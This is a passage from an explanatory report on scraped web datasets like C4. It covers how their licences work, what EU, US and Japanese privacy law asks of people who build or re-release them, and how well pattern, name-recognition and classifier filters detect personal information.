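Under clause 6.2, repeated and systematic extraction of small parts may also add up to a substantial part. There is no set percentage at which a part becomes substantial. Someone publishing 1,000 new pages every week would need about 70 years to reach 1% of C4, so an occasional release of this size is unlikely to cause trouble.

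If 960 pages are insubstantial, the conditions in clause 4.2 probably do not apply to her. The wording leaves some doubt, because the definition of a derivative database starts with any database "based upon" the original, which could include a subset of any size. She can avoid the question cheaply by following ODC-By anyway. Her position would then be as follows:

- **Ai2's licence.** She publishes the pages under ODC-By, includes a link to it and keeps the existing notices. Nothing obliges her to report the deletion, although users would benefit from knowing about it.
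- **Common Crawl's terms.** According to C4's card they bind her as a user of the content, and she should pass the reference on with her copy.
- **The authors of the 960 pages.** She needs their permission or an exception such as fair use. The small size of her sample helps much less here. To Ai2 she has taken 0.0003% of a dataset, but to the author of a page she has republished nearly all of it.
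- **The people described on those pages.** Data protection law may give her duties towards them, whatever the licence. Removing the 40 worst pages does not settle whether she may publish the personal information on the rest.

These conclusions are an interpretation of the texts. Only the points about "substantial" are based on what Creative Commons and the Court of Justice have said about the term.

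Deleting the 40 pages could also reveal which ones they were, because they are still in C4. If her original sample was a continuous block of records, anyone could compare her version with C4 and recover the pages she considered most sensitive. A random sample avoids this, as long as she doesn't publish the list of pages she drew or the random seed that would reproduce it.

She might also want to forbid users from re-identifying people, for instance by connecting a forum nickname to a real name. Clause 4.4 prohibits further restrictions on "the exercise of the rights granted or affirmed under this License", which could be read as either allowing or ruling out such a ban.

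On one reading, her ban would breach the clause. ODC-By grants use of the database in every field of activity, so a user barred from searching the pages for one purpose has less freedom than Ai2 gave them. The small size of her sample may not prevent a breach, because the word "affirmed" arguably extends the clause to the freedom that section 6.2 preserves for insubstantial parts.

The other reading starts from the licence's definition of "use", which covers only acts that copyright or database rights restrict, such as copying and distribution. Working out who someone is isn't such an act. Clause 2.4 also leaves privacy rights outside the licence, so a rule that protects them would not reduce any right that ODC-By grants. This reading seems better for a ban on the act of re-identification alone, but it would not justify a rule that only approved researchers may copy the data.

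Under either reading, a contractual ban binds only the people who agree to it, and someone who gets the file from a friend may not have agreed to it. Jane Roe is not a party to the contract and in many countries could not enforce it. The researcher could avoid the conflict with 4.4 by replacing the ban with a request, but a request will not stop anyone who wants to identify Jane.

The researcher has more freedom with material she owns. Open Data Commons, which publishes ODC-By, invites database makers to put a separate licence on the contents. She could license her notes on why she kept each page this way, for example, but not the pages, which she does not own.

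### Other ways to release scraped material

Creative Commons licences cover more than ODC-By does. Version 4.0 applies to a database's contents as well as its structure, so a publisher who puts CC BY 4.0 on a scraped dataset may seem to offer rights in other people's work. Creative Commons therefore tells publishers to get permission from the people who created the contents or to mark clearly what the licence excludes. CC BY 4.0 does not license privacy or publicity rights, except that licensors waive their own as far as the licensed use requires.

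CommonPool's table of captions and image addresses has a CC BY 4.0 licence, but Hong and colleagues point out that this doesn't cover the images themselves. CommonPool's makers intended it for academic research and do not condone its use in deployed models, but the licence allows commercial use, so their stated intent is not binding. By the time of the study, people had downloaded CommonPool's family of datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024.

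When a publisher releases links instead of pictures, it copies fewer pictures but leaves users to deal with the pictures' owners. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) projects that 122 million CommonPool samples, or about 1% of the dataset, carry copyright information. About 60% of the samples from the most common domains come from sites that restrict scraping. The captions are also other people's words, and the openly licensed table includes them, so anyone who downloads only the table still gets the captions that link full names to religion or sexual orientation.

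Some publishers separate the scraped pages from their own work more strictly. The licence for *Babbar26 main x genre* (2026), a set of web pages labelled for genre and main text, covers only the annotations and allows only non-commercial use. Researchers at academic or research institutions can apply for access to the pages. The makers acknowledge that profiles, forum threads and customer reviews may contain personal data, and see the restriction as a way to limit its spread.

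| Dataset | What the publisher licenses | How users get the pages or images |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | The collection, under ODC-By | Open download of cleaned text |
| CommonPool | Captions and links, under CC BY 4.0 | Users fetch the images from the original sites |
| Babbar26 | Annotations, under CC BY-NC 4.0 | On application, for non-commercial research |
| ReGKG-2025 | Records derived from news articles, under CC BY 4.0 | Users follow pointers to web archives |

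Babbar26's arrangement protects the people described better than the others do, because it limits who can read the pages. ReGKG-2025 omits the article text, but this mainly addresses copyright. Its 281,620 records still include fields for the people, places and quotations that software found in each article. A record that places a named person in a story about a crime can harm that person even without the article text.

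OpenWebSearch.eu's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)* requires users to follow each content owner's terms and respect technical restrictions such as robots.txt. This is clearer about who owns what than C4's two layers, but it would be very hard to obey at the scale of a web crawl, where a user might need to read the terms of millions of sites.

A publisher who applies CC0 to a database waives all their copyright and related rights in it and its contents, and asks for nothing in return, not even attribution. But they can waive only their own rights. Putting CC0 on a spreadsheet of patient data would waive the compiler's copyright but would not change the patients' legal protection.

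### Datasets built only from openly licensed text

Another approach is to choose texts whose authors have already allowed reuse. If the licences are genuine, this closes the copyright gap that ODC-By leaves. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset for a Dutch language model, with 36 billion tokens of Dutch text and much more English text and code. The text must be in the public domain or under CC0 or CC BY, and the code must be under one of a few permissive licences.

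Van Oort and colleagues exclude texts whose licences forbid commercial use or the sharing of adapted versions, because a model might legally count as an adaptation of its training data. They also exclude texts whose licences require adaptations to carry the same terms, which rules out Wikipedia. The law on this is unsettled, and they deliberately take the cautious side.

The team is equally cautious about Common Crawl. EU copyright law lets people mine publicly available works unless the owners opt out in a machine-readable way. Owners can opt out by means other than robots.txt, and no existing crawler recognises every method with an acceptable error rate. A page that robots.txt allowed Common Crawl to fetch may therefore still carry a valid opt-out, so the team took only permissively licensed pages from the crawl.

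To find them, it used the Common Crawl Creative Commons Corpus, or C5, which is not a successor to C4. C5's software looks for a licence in the metadata, links and other elements of each page's HTML. It records where the licence appeared and whether the page contains conflicting licences. The first release covers seven crawls and contains 148 million pages in eight languages, including 2.8 million in Dutch.

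A licence on a page may not apply to its text. For example, a footer might mention CC BY only because the site's icons carry that licence. To avoid such mistakes, Van Oort and colleagues filtered C5 further. They grouped its pages by domain and removed those without CC0, a public domain mark or CC BY. They then kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, where it usually applies to the whole site. A person can then check each site once instead of checking thousands of pages. This method has high precision but lower recall, because it discards openly licensed articles whose licence appears only below the text.

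A licence in a site's footer does not prove that the site owner had the right to grant it. *The Common Pile v0.1* uses the term "license laundering" for the redistribution of a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, typically by someone who does not own the work. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) reduce this risk in *The German Commons*, a collection of openly licensed German text, by taking texts mainly from libraries, universities, public bodies and other established providers. They do not audit each licence, and they acknowledge that some may be wrong.

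The German Commons requires an explicit licence for every document and rejects datasets licensed only as a collection. That rule excludes C4 and most other web datasets. Applying stricter licence and quality criteria to the German part of an earlier open collection reduced it from 112 billion tokens to 70 billion. Further sources raised the total to 154.56 billion, about the size of C4, although the two counts use different methods. There is now enough openly licensed text to fill a dataset of about C4's size, even in German.

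This selection probably also lowers the privacy risk, mostly as a side effect. Nearly half of the German Commons' tokens come from news, almost all of it in historical newspapers, and many of the people named there are long dead. But the dataset also includes court decisions, video transcripts, 8.35 million documents from Wikipedia discussions and almost a million reader comments from an Austrian newspaper. A reader can license her comment about her brother's drinking without his consent.

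Gienapp and colleagues list personal information as a risk separate from copyright, and remove personal details from openly licensed texts. Van Oort and colleagues turned entries from Wikidata, a public database of facts under CC0, into Dutch sentences for training. The licence allowed them to use every entry about a person, but they left out everyone without a Wikipedia page.

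## What does privacy law ask of people who build or re-release these datasets?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data about living people, with no general exemption for information that anyone can read. A company therefore needs a legal reason to copy a person's phone number from a public web page into a dataset. Several US states define personal data almost as broadly but exempt much "publicly available" information, so the same copy may fall outside California's main privacy law.

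### What California and Oregon exempt

The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to information that identifies or describes a particular person or household, or could reasonably be linked to one. It exempts:

- information that governments lawfully make available from their records
- information that a business has a reasonable basis to believe the person lawfully made public, or that comes from "widely distributed media"
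- information from someone to whom the person disclosed it, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience
- truthful information on a matter of public concern, if the business obtained it lawfully.

Biometric information, such as a faceprint, does not count as publicly available if a business collects it without the person's knowledge. A stolen customer list should not become exempt when the thief posts it online, because the exemption for publicly available information includes the word "lawfully". But the exemption also covers sensitive information, so a health detail gets no extra protection once it counts as publicly available.

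Oregon's Consumer Privacy Act has a shorter list. It exempts data that is lawfully available through government records or widely distributed media, and data that a company reasonably understands the person to have lawfully made public. It does not exempt information merely because someone else passed it on. On that wording, the two laws would probably treat some typical scraped pages like this:

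| Page | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| A state's voter list, copied by a private site | Exempt if the state lawfully released it | The same |
| Jane Roe's public post about her own HIV treatment | Exempt if the business reasonably believes she posted it | The same |
| A post about a sister's drinking | Exempt if the sister told the writer without restricting who could know | Covered, unless the forum counts as widely distributed media |

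California's law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so it does not cover Ai2 or most universities. Oregon's law has applied to many non-profits since July 2025, if they handle data about enough of the state's residents.

Hong and colleagues argue that exemptions like these leave too much scraping unregulated. They expect any large scraped dataset to contain personal data in the legal sense, as CommonPool did. Because one dataset can be used to train many models, they would rather regulate the dataset, as the "root", than deal with each model's harms separately. They also don't regard opt-out tools as meaningful consent, because people must first discover that they are in a dataset and then work to get out. They want lawmakers to redefine "publicly available" so that it limits AI development based on indiscriminate scraping.

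Their argument is strongest for pages that someone else posted, since the person described never chose to make anything public. Even under the current wording, a business that copies billions of pages may struggle to show a "reasonable basis to believe" anything about who posted a particular page. But the exemptions also let businesses such as newspapers and search engines use public facts without asking each person, and a narrower definition would have to keep allowing this.

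### The EU's draft guidelines on scraping

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* on 7 July 2026. The consultation closed on 30 October, and in mid-November the EDPB still listed only the first version on its consultation page. The law firm Reed Smith thinks a final text is unlikely before the end of the year (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects no major changes of structure (*Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR*, 2026).

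The draft guidelines cover private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, or that reuse a dataset someone else scraped. They leave out public bodies, and data brokers that supply datasets without intending to train models themselves. They also seem to leave out Common Crawl. The GDPR can still apply to organisations that the guidelines omit. It generally applies to an organisation outside the EU, such as Ai2, only if the organisation offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

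Responsibility under the GDPR falls mainly on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on a controller's behalf. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), a detailed account by a marketing news site, describes how the EDPB would divide these roles:

- If an AI developer hires a company to scrape and gives it documented instructions, the developer is the controller and the scraper is generally a processor.
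- If the developer reuses a dataset that another organisation scraped independently, each is the controller of its own activities. The scraper is not, in principle, responsible for the reuse.
- If two organisations jointly decide to build a model and choose what to scrape for it, they are joint controllers, even if only one of them does the scraping.

A company that trains on C4 would normally be an independent reuser, so it could not defend itself by pointing out that Common Crawl collected the pages or Ai2 published them.

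### The three conditions for legitimate interest

Every controller needs one of the GDPR's legal bases. The EDPB considers consent mostly unworkable for scraping because a scraper has no contact with most of the people on the pages. Posting something publicly is not consent to AI training, and neither is the absence of a robots.txt file. This leaves "legitimate interest", for which the controller must meet three conditions.

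A **legitimate interest** must be lawful, real and precisely defined. The EDPB accepts, for example, developing a conversational agent or a fraud detector. A developer of a general-purpose model with no settled use can cite a broader aim, such as commercial development or scientific research.

Under the **necessity** test, the developer must need the personal data and have no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. The EDPB suggests that narrower collection criteria may be crucial, so that a scraper does not take "a wide part of the internet". C4 is a hard case because Common Crawl gathered its pages without targeting any particular subject. A developer who argues that a general language model needs varied text would still have to explain why it needs real phone numbers.

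**Balance.** The interests and rights of the people described must not override the developer's interest. The EDPB counts the following against the developer:

- private kinds of data, such as financial details or someone's location, and data about children
- the loss of control when a scraper takes something published for one purpose and uses it for another
- the risk that people will censor themselves if they expect scrapers to collect whatever they write
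- the difficulty of removing anything from a trained model.

It also matters whether people could reasonably expect their posts to be scraped. They could if the site is open to all, permits scraping and tells its users that others might scrape their posts, but not if it blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training. This is a problem for datasets that predate many sites' objections. A developer of CommonPool's download tool told Hong and colleagues that the tool does not check sites' current robots.txt files, so someone who downloads the images today may take them from sites that now disallow crawling.

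A developer can improve the balance with safeguards, such as excluding risky sources, publishing a list of scraped sites, offering an opt-out and limiting how much a model memorises. In the EDPB's example of a text-based system that would generally pass, the developer uses only freely accessible pages that people have clearly chosen to make public, excludes copyrighted content, guards against memorisation and discloses its sources. A model trained on C4 would not fit this example, because most of C4's text is under copyright and much of the personal information in it comes from third parties. It could still pass on other grounds, but the developer would have to show why.

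### Collecting less, and telling people

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data necessary for the purpose. This does not prohibit large datasets. The EDPB lists measures to take before and after collection, and the table compares some of them with how C4 was made in 2019.

| EDPB recommendation | C4 |
|---|---|
| Set precise criteria before collecting | Common Crawl chose pages by links between domains, and Google's researchers later kept the English ones |
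| Leave out sites that object through robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, or CAPTCHA tests | Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt as it stood in April 2019 |
| Leave out kinds of site that typically hold sensitive data, such as platforms mainly for minors | No such rule |
| Filter out categories such as bank transactions, where possible | No such filter, and some transaction logs remain |
| After collection, remove strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers | No such filter, and about 19 million phone numbers remain |
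| Record when the data was collected | Each record has the time of the crawl |

No one can now change how Common Crawl gathered the pages, but anyone who re-releases C4 can still apply the filters designed for use after collection, although they are imperfect.

Controllers must normally also tell people that they hold data about them. A controller that did not get the data from the person can skip individual notices if sending them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. In one EDPB example, a developer has twenty years of forum and social media posts, with no direct identifiers for the writers, and need not contact each one. In another, a developer has recent posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, along with their names and email addresses, and must notify them individually.

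Even when the exception applies, the controller must publish a privacy notice. Reed Smith says the ideal notice would include a searchable list of domains with collection dates. Someone who reuses a dataset should also link to the original scraper's site and explain how the scraper collected the data. C4 includes web addresses and crawl times, so such a list would be easy to produce, but few of the people on those pages would know to look for it.

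### Sensitive information collected by accident

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other matters, unless a specific exception applies. A separate rule allows the use of criminal records only under official control or where the law authorises it. A legitimate interest is not enough by itself to justify using either kind of data.

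This ban seems almost impossible to reconcile with a web crawl, since a crawler must fetch a page before it can detect that the page describes someone's illness. The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Four people had asked Google to remove search results that linked to pages about them, including one about a criminal conviction. The Court held that the ban also applies to search engines, but because an operator is responsible for listing pages rather than writing them, it applies only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator must check a result when the person concerned asks, but need not screen the whole web in advance.

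The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can cover some scraping for AI, if the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and could not easily have detected it beforehand. But it expects more of the developer than the Court asked of Google. The developer should filter before collection, delete sensitive data when it finds any or someone asks, test whether the model reveals any, and monitor the model's output after release.

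Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, disputes the comparison with search engines. A search engine can remove a result for one person, who can then check that it has gone. A developer cannot remove a person's data from a trained model in this way and can only filter the model's output. The objection is strong for models but weaker for datasets, because a publisher can delete a record from its own copy of C4, though not from copies that other people have already downloaded.

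Japanese law calls sensitive information "special care-required personal information". Minamoto and colleagues list its eleven types, which include race, creed, social status, medical history, disability, criminal record and having been the victim of a crime, but not sexual orientation. Information remains protected after it appears online or in a newspaper, though not after the person's death. Anyone who acquires such information or passes it to others generally needs the person's consent. Exceptions include academic research by academic institutions and information that the person, a public body or the press has made public. The exceptions could cover Jane Roe's own post about her treatment, but not a relative's post about it if a company is using the data.

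On 2 June 2023, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI that it should keep special care-required information out of its training datasets, and delete or appropriately process any that got in. At the rate implied by Minamoto and colleagues' hand check, the full Japanese web corpus of 184 million texts would contain roughly 560,000 sensitive ones, with a plausible range of 280,000 to 960,000. A company cannot realistically ask everyone in those texts for consent, so it has to rely on an exception or on filtering.

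### An example: a university publishes 960 pages

Suppose the researcher who removed 40 sensitive pages from a sample of 1,000 C4 pages works at a university in the EU. The university would normally be the controller, not the researcher. If the university is public, the scraping guidelines do not cover it, but the GDPR still applies, including its special provisions for research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), another consultation draft, explains these provisions.

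The project must be genuine research. The EDPB lists six signs of this: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can check, independent and qualified researchers, the aim of adding to society's knowledge, and the potential to contribute something new. Researchers whose project shows all six can presume that it qualifies. Filtering and labelling pages for the project can also qualify.

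The university then needs a legal basis. Public authorities cannot use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so a public university would usually rely on a national law that makes research one of its tasks in the public interest. A private university could use legitimate interest, and the research would count heavily in its favour when it weighs its interests against those of the people in the data. It would still have to show that it needs to process the personal data. At C4's average rates, 960 pages would contain about 20 email addresses and 50 phone numbers, and a study of how people filter pages probably does not need the real addresses and numbers.

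For sensitive information on the pages she kept, the university also needs an exception to Article 9. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB sets a high threshold for this and requires a deliberate act by the person concerned. Jane Roe's post might meet that threshold if the forum made clear that anyone could read it, but someone else's post about their brother would not. Researchers can check this for 960 pages but not for 365 million. Some countries, including Germany and Denmark, also have laws that allow research on sensitive data with certain safeguards.

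The duty to inform people is lighter for research. The EDPB accepts that individual notices may take disproportionate effort when there are many people, their contact details are hard to find, or the data is old, for example more than ten years. But writing to 20 email addresses is not much work, so the university should probably do that and put a public notice online for everyone else.

If someone asks the university to delete their data, the university can refuse on research grounds only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB considers this less likely when a project covers many people. Losing one page of 960 would rarely seriously impair a study, so the university should usually agree to the request.

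Publishing the data is the hardest step to justify. The EDPB requires researchers to anonymise data where the research allows it, and otherwise to replace identifying details where possible. It considers publishing directly identifiable data normally appropriate only with consent or in certain fields, such as political research on public figures. A shared research database can benefit from the research provisions, but the EDPB expects its operator to limit access, typically to projects in particular fields, and an open download under ODC-By doesn't do this.

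The research provisions therefore help the university collect and study the pages much more than they help it publish them on the open web. The safest option would be to replace the names and contact details and give the text only to researchers who apply for it. The EDPB also suggests contractual bans on re-identification, though ODC-By may not allow them.

### Too weak, or impossible to follow?

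The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, told the EDPB in October 2026 that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful and that the EDPB's draft should be firmer about it. EPIC also objects to the gap for data brokers. The draft's advice on choosing sources and assessing risks does not apply to a broker that scrapes the web for general resale, even if an AI company later buys the data.

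EPIC is right that this gap is important, because collection is the best time to leave a page out. The draft appears to omit the organisation that crawled the pages in C4. The GDPR may still bind such an organisation, but it would have no specific guidance on how to comply. EPIC's broader claim is harder to accept as a description of current law, since the EDPB, which represents the authorities that enforce the GDPR, has given an example of scraping that would generally be lawful.

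Privacy World makes nearly the opposite complaint about the EDPB's draft. It says the EDPB admits that an untargeted crawler may not know what personal data it has collected, yet asks the controller to define criteria and filter categories before it can know. It also argues that the duty to inform people achieves little, since almost nobody reads a notice on a developer's website. It concludes that a developer who follows the draft will have documented its precautions well but may have done little to reduce the intrusion on people's privacy.

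This objection applies better to a crawler than to someone who reuses a dataset. A crawler is processing each page for the first time, while a developer who downloads C4 can search all of it before training or publishing anything. The audit by Subramani and colleagues showed that searching for contact details, at least, is feasible at this scale. A rule that required developers to find every description of an illness would amount to a ban, because that isn't feasible. The EDPB's draft seems to avoid such a ban where the collection is incidental, but it doesn't make clear how much filtering is enough.

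Privacy World also questions the EDPB's use of copyright in the balancing test. A privacy regulator cannot normally rule on whether a scraper has infringed a website's copyright or database right, and it may not have the contracts and other evidence needed to decide. A developer could therefore fail the test because of a copyright question that no court has decided.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

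The EU may soon make it easier to use personal data for AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws (summarised in Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Under their version, a new Article 88bis would state that developers may use personal data to build and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already rely on this basis, so the article would settle a legal dispute more than introduce a new practice. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb expects a much larger effect. Its *AI* (2026) calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would put companies' interests above people's rights almost automatically. The safeguards the member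 states mention, including the right to object, already apply to such processing.

The disagreement is largely about whether the balancing condition would still apply. Article 88bis refers to the existing provision on legitimate interest, which includes that condition. The EDPB's advice would remain useful if courts kept applying the condition in full, but much of it would no longer apply if they read the new article as settling the balance in advance. In either case, the article might not help someone who only publishes a dataset, since it is about developing and operating AI.

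*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states would also keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. Scraped names and phone numbers would therefore still be covered. None of these changes to the GDPR is law yet. In early October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the groups in the European Parliament were still far apart. The Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a final text with the member states and the Commission.

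## How do automatic filters find personal information, and what do they miss?

At the scale of C4, only a program can do the filtering that the EDPB recommends. Dataset builders can choose between four kinds of detector, listed here from the cheapest to run to the most expensive:

- Patterns (regular expressions) match the layout of a string, and checking rules then discard matches that are probably something else.
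- Name recognition uses a trained model to label words as people, places or organisations, based on the words around them.
- Small classifiers learn from labelled examples. Some mark individual details, and others label a whole text, for example as one that reveals somebody's medical history.
- Large language models follow written instructions, such as a request to flag any document that links a named person to an illness.

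### Patterns and checking rules

A simple pattern for North American phone numbers might require a space, three digits, an optional hyphen, three more digits, another optional hyphen and four digits, with no digit after them. The table shows how it would handle the numbers in this invented sentence: "Ring Jane on 406-555-0142 about receipt 3105550178, or try her sister in Leeds on 0113 496 0042."

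| String | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 406-555-0142 | Hit | It has the expected groups of digits |
| 3105550178 | False alarm | The receipt number has ten digits, and the hyphens are optional |
| 0113 496 0042 | Miss | The British number begins with a group of four |

The pattern's precision is 50% because one of the two strings it marks is a phone number, and its recall is also 50% because it finds one of the two phone numbers in the sentence. Requiring hyphens would stop the pattern from marking the receipt number, but would also make it miss every phone number typed without them.

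Checking rules can remove some false alarms without this cost. Subramani and colleagues wrote a set of them for the R&R detectors ("regexes and rules"), which they released in 2026 with *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. R&R improves on the patterns that Elazar and colleagues used to audit ten datasets. The main additions are:

- R&R drops a phone number or IP address if a word such as "ISBN", "patent", "receipt" or "tracking" appears in the 20 characters before it.
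- It also drops one if the text just before it contains almost no letters, as in a long list of figures.
- A phone number must have a real area code, followed by a valid group of three digits. Placeholders such as 123-456-7890 do not count.
- New patterns cover phone numbers with the +1 country code, the longer IP addresses of the IPv6 standard, and more of the characters that an email address may contain.

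In the invented sentence, the word "receipt" would remove the false alarm. But the rules can also make R&R miss real phone numbers. "Case" is on the same list, presumably because court cases have long reference numbers, so R&R would miss the number in "In case of fire call 406-555-0142". It would still miss the number in Leeds.

Subramani and colleagues ran R&R and the older detectors over the whole Pile and checked 1,750 matches by hand, 250 for each of the four R&R detectors and three older ones. They drew the matches from five broad groups of sources, such as academic writing and dialogue. R&R did better in 17 of the 20 combinations of information type and source. Its advantage was largest for phone numbers, where the older patterns were almost always wrong and R&R was right about 30% of the time on average. For IP addresses, the difference could be due to chance.

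They then estimated how many of R&R's finds in the Pile were real. Dividing that estimate by the number of finds gives the implied precision for the whole dataset.

| Type | R&R finds | Estimated real ones | Implied precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 16.39 million | 12.62 million | 0.77 |
| IP address | 7.80 million | 4.41 million | 0.57 |
| Phone number | 1.28 million | 0.28 million | 0.22 |
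| Phone number with +1 | 172,000 | 29,000 | 0.17 |

Removing every string flagged as an email address would delete about 12.6 million actual addresses and 3.8 million other strings. Almost four out of five strings flagged as phone numbers without a country code are not phone numbers.

The number 2147483647 is one such false alarm. It is the largest whole number that fits in a common 32-bit format (2³¹ − 1), and programmers often write it into their code under the name MAXINT. It also looks like the phone number (214) 748-3647, because it has ten digits, 214 is a Dallas area code, and 748 is a valid next group. R&R's published rules exclude it, along with 1234567890 and the first ten digits of pi, but they will still wrongly flag other ten-digit numbers that begin with valid codes.

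Like the earlier audits, the study measures only precision, so it does not count the personal details that R&R missed. Subramani and colleagues considered it infeasible to read whole documents without a large pool of annotators, all of whom would have seen the personal information.

The number of missed details could be large. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains 38 million phone numbers, more than a hundred times R&R's figure. They checked by hand and estimated the older phone pattern's precision at 65%, while the new check found it was near zero. Perhaps the first check accepted many numbers that weren't phone numbers, or R&R misses millions of real ones. Its main phone pattern needs a space before the number, for instance, so it skips "tel:406-555-0142". It is impossible to tell how much each explanation contributes without measuring recall.

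### Email addresses in a filtered dataset

Patterns work best on email addresses, and there is evidence that they can remove nearly all of the ordinary ones from a large dataset. Hugging Face's researchers and others built FineWeb2, a dataset in more than a thousand languages, from Common Crawl, using a pipeline that replaces email addresses with placeholders. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, audited the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part and examined the text of about one in 13.

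Of the 2.03 million sampled documents, about 76,000 (3.74%) contained placeholders and about 180 (0.009%) contained a surviving email address, a ratio of roughly 400 to one. At the same rate, the whole Slovak part would have about 2,400 documents with a surviving address. C4, which had no such filter, contains millions of addresses.

Both figures may omit some email addresses, because counting the ones left after filtering also requires detecting them. A search for addresses in the usual format would overlook "jane.roe at example dot org".

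The audit also did not count names or life stories. Suppose a page contains the sentence "Jane Roe, who has lived with HIV since 2014, answers questions at jane.roe@example.org." A filter for email addresses would remove the address but leave her name and HIV status. The audit would then count the page as a success, although its most sensitive information remains.

### Name recognition and Presidio

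Finding Jane's name requires a different method, because names have no fixed layout. Presidio uses a name-recognition model from spaCy, a free language-processing library. Such a model learns from sentences in which people have marked the names. It can then label "Roe" as a person in "Roe told the court", even if that name was not in its training examples.

Only about half of the items that Presidio marked as names in C4 were correct. Removing every name would also remove much of a dataset's history and literature.

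Presidio's other recognisers cause false alarms too. *AnonShield* (2026) tested several ways of removing identifying details from reports on software vulnerabilities. Presidio's standard recognisers had a recall of 96.7% but a precision of only 71.6%, mainly because they marked software versions such as 2.4.51 as dates or IP addresses. Using a selected subset of recognisers raised precision to about 92% without changing recall. Builders can therefore reduce false alarms by turning off recognisers that don't suit their text.

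Speed is harder to fix. Subramani and colleagues describe Presidio as slightly better than pattern matching but too slow for datasets the size of the Pile. Gienapp and colleagues did use it on the German Commons, alongside pattern matching, but only to replace contact details, card and bank account numbers, IP addresses and web addresses, leaving names in the text. They call these changes "surface-level modifications" and acknowledge that the protection is limited.

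### Small models that mask personal details

Several companies have recently released small models that use context to find both names and numbers. One of the best known, OpenAI's Privacy Filter, has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. It assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as a private person's name, address or phone number, or to none. Unlike a filter that only matches patterns, it is meant not to flag a shop's phone number.

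De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.98 on a benchmark of invented texts in six languages. They also tested how much the model depends on explicit clues, such as "This is my home landline number". Each example had three versions, with the clue before the number, after it, or left out. The table gives the recall for each version.

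| Detail | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Name | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Phone number | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Date | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Address | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The model therefore misses about two thirds of phone numbers that appear alone, which patterns find easily if the layout is familiar. But it finds some details that patterns would miss. Its recall was 0.67 on examples that spelled out digits as words. On examples that disguised email or web addresses, for example by writing "dot" for the full stop, recall was 0.98, though precision fell to 0.56. A builder might do best to combine the two methods, though this would produce more false alarms.

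Other tests give Privacy Filter lower scores. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.63 on 100 short invented examples. Addresses outside the English-speaking world were the largest group of misses. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 longer documents, most based on real ones. Its score, from 0 to 1, rises when a model masks clearly private details and falls when it masks harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, and the large language models averaged 0.71.

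Such differences arise partly because benchmarks differ in what they expect a detector to find. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) used a language model to relabel a benchmark by the maker of the one on which Privacy Filter did so well. Their stricter definitions eliminated 59% to 86% of the original labels for five types of identifier, including passport and credit card numbers. One discarded label marked "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that never mentioned a passport. A model can score highly on such a benchmark by learning its labelling conventions.

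Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, then trained a detector with 141 million parameters on 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets, all relabelled in the same way. Before comparing it with larger models, including Privacy Filter, they adjusted every model to the same low rate of false alarms on 100,000 real chatbot conversations. The small detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons using their own labels and in 9 of 14 using the original labels. It also ran 2 to 10 times faster than the others.

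Holding the false-alarm rate fixed is sensible for web data because most pages contain no personal information. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the pages in C4 would produce more than 3.6 million false alarms.

These models still mainly detect identifiers. Hsu and Berlin's detector covers 12 types of personal information, but not names or illnesses. Privacy Filter covers names, but OpenAI trained it to leave much of the surrounding context in place unless it is strongly linked to a person. It would probably leave the sentence about the brother in psychiatric wards unchanged.

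### A classifier for illness, crime and disability

Minamoto and colleagues tried to detect this kind of information in Japanese web text. Running a large language model over the whole corpus was impractical, so they trained faster classifiers on texts that two small language models had flagged and a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, had confirmed.

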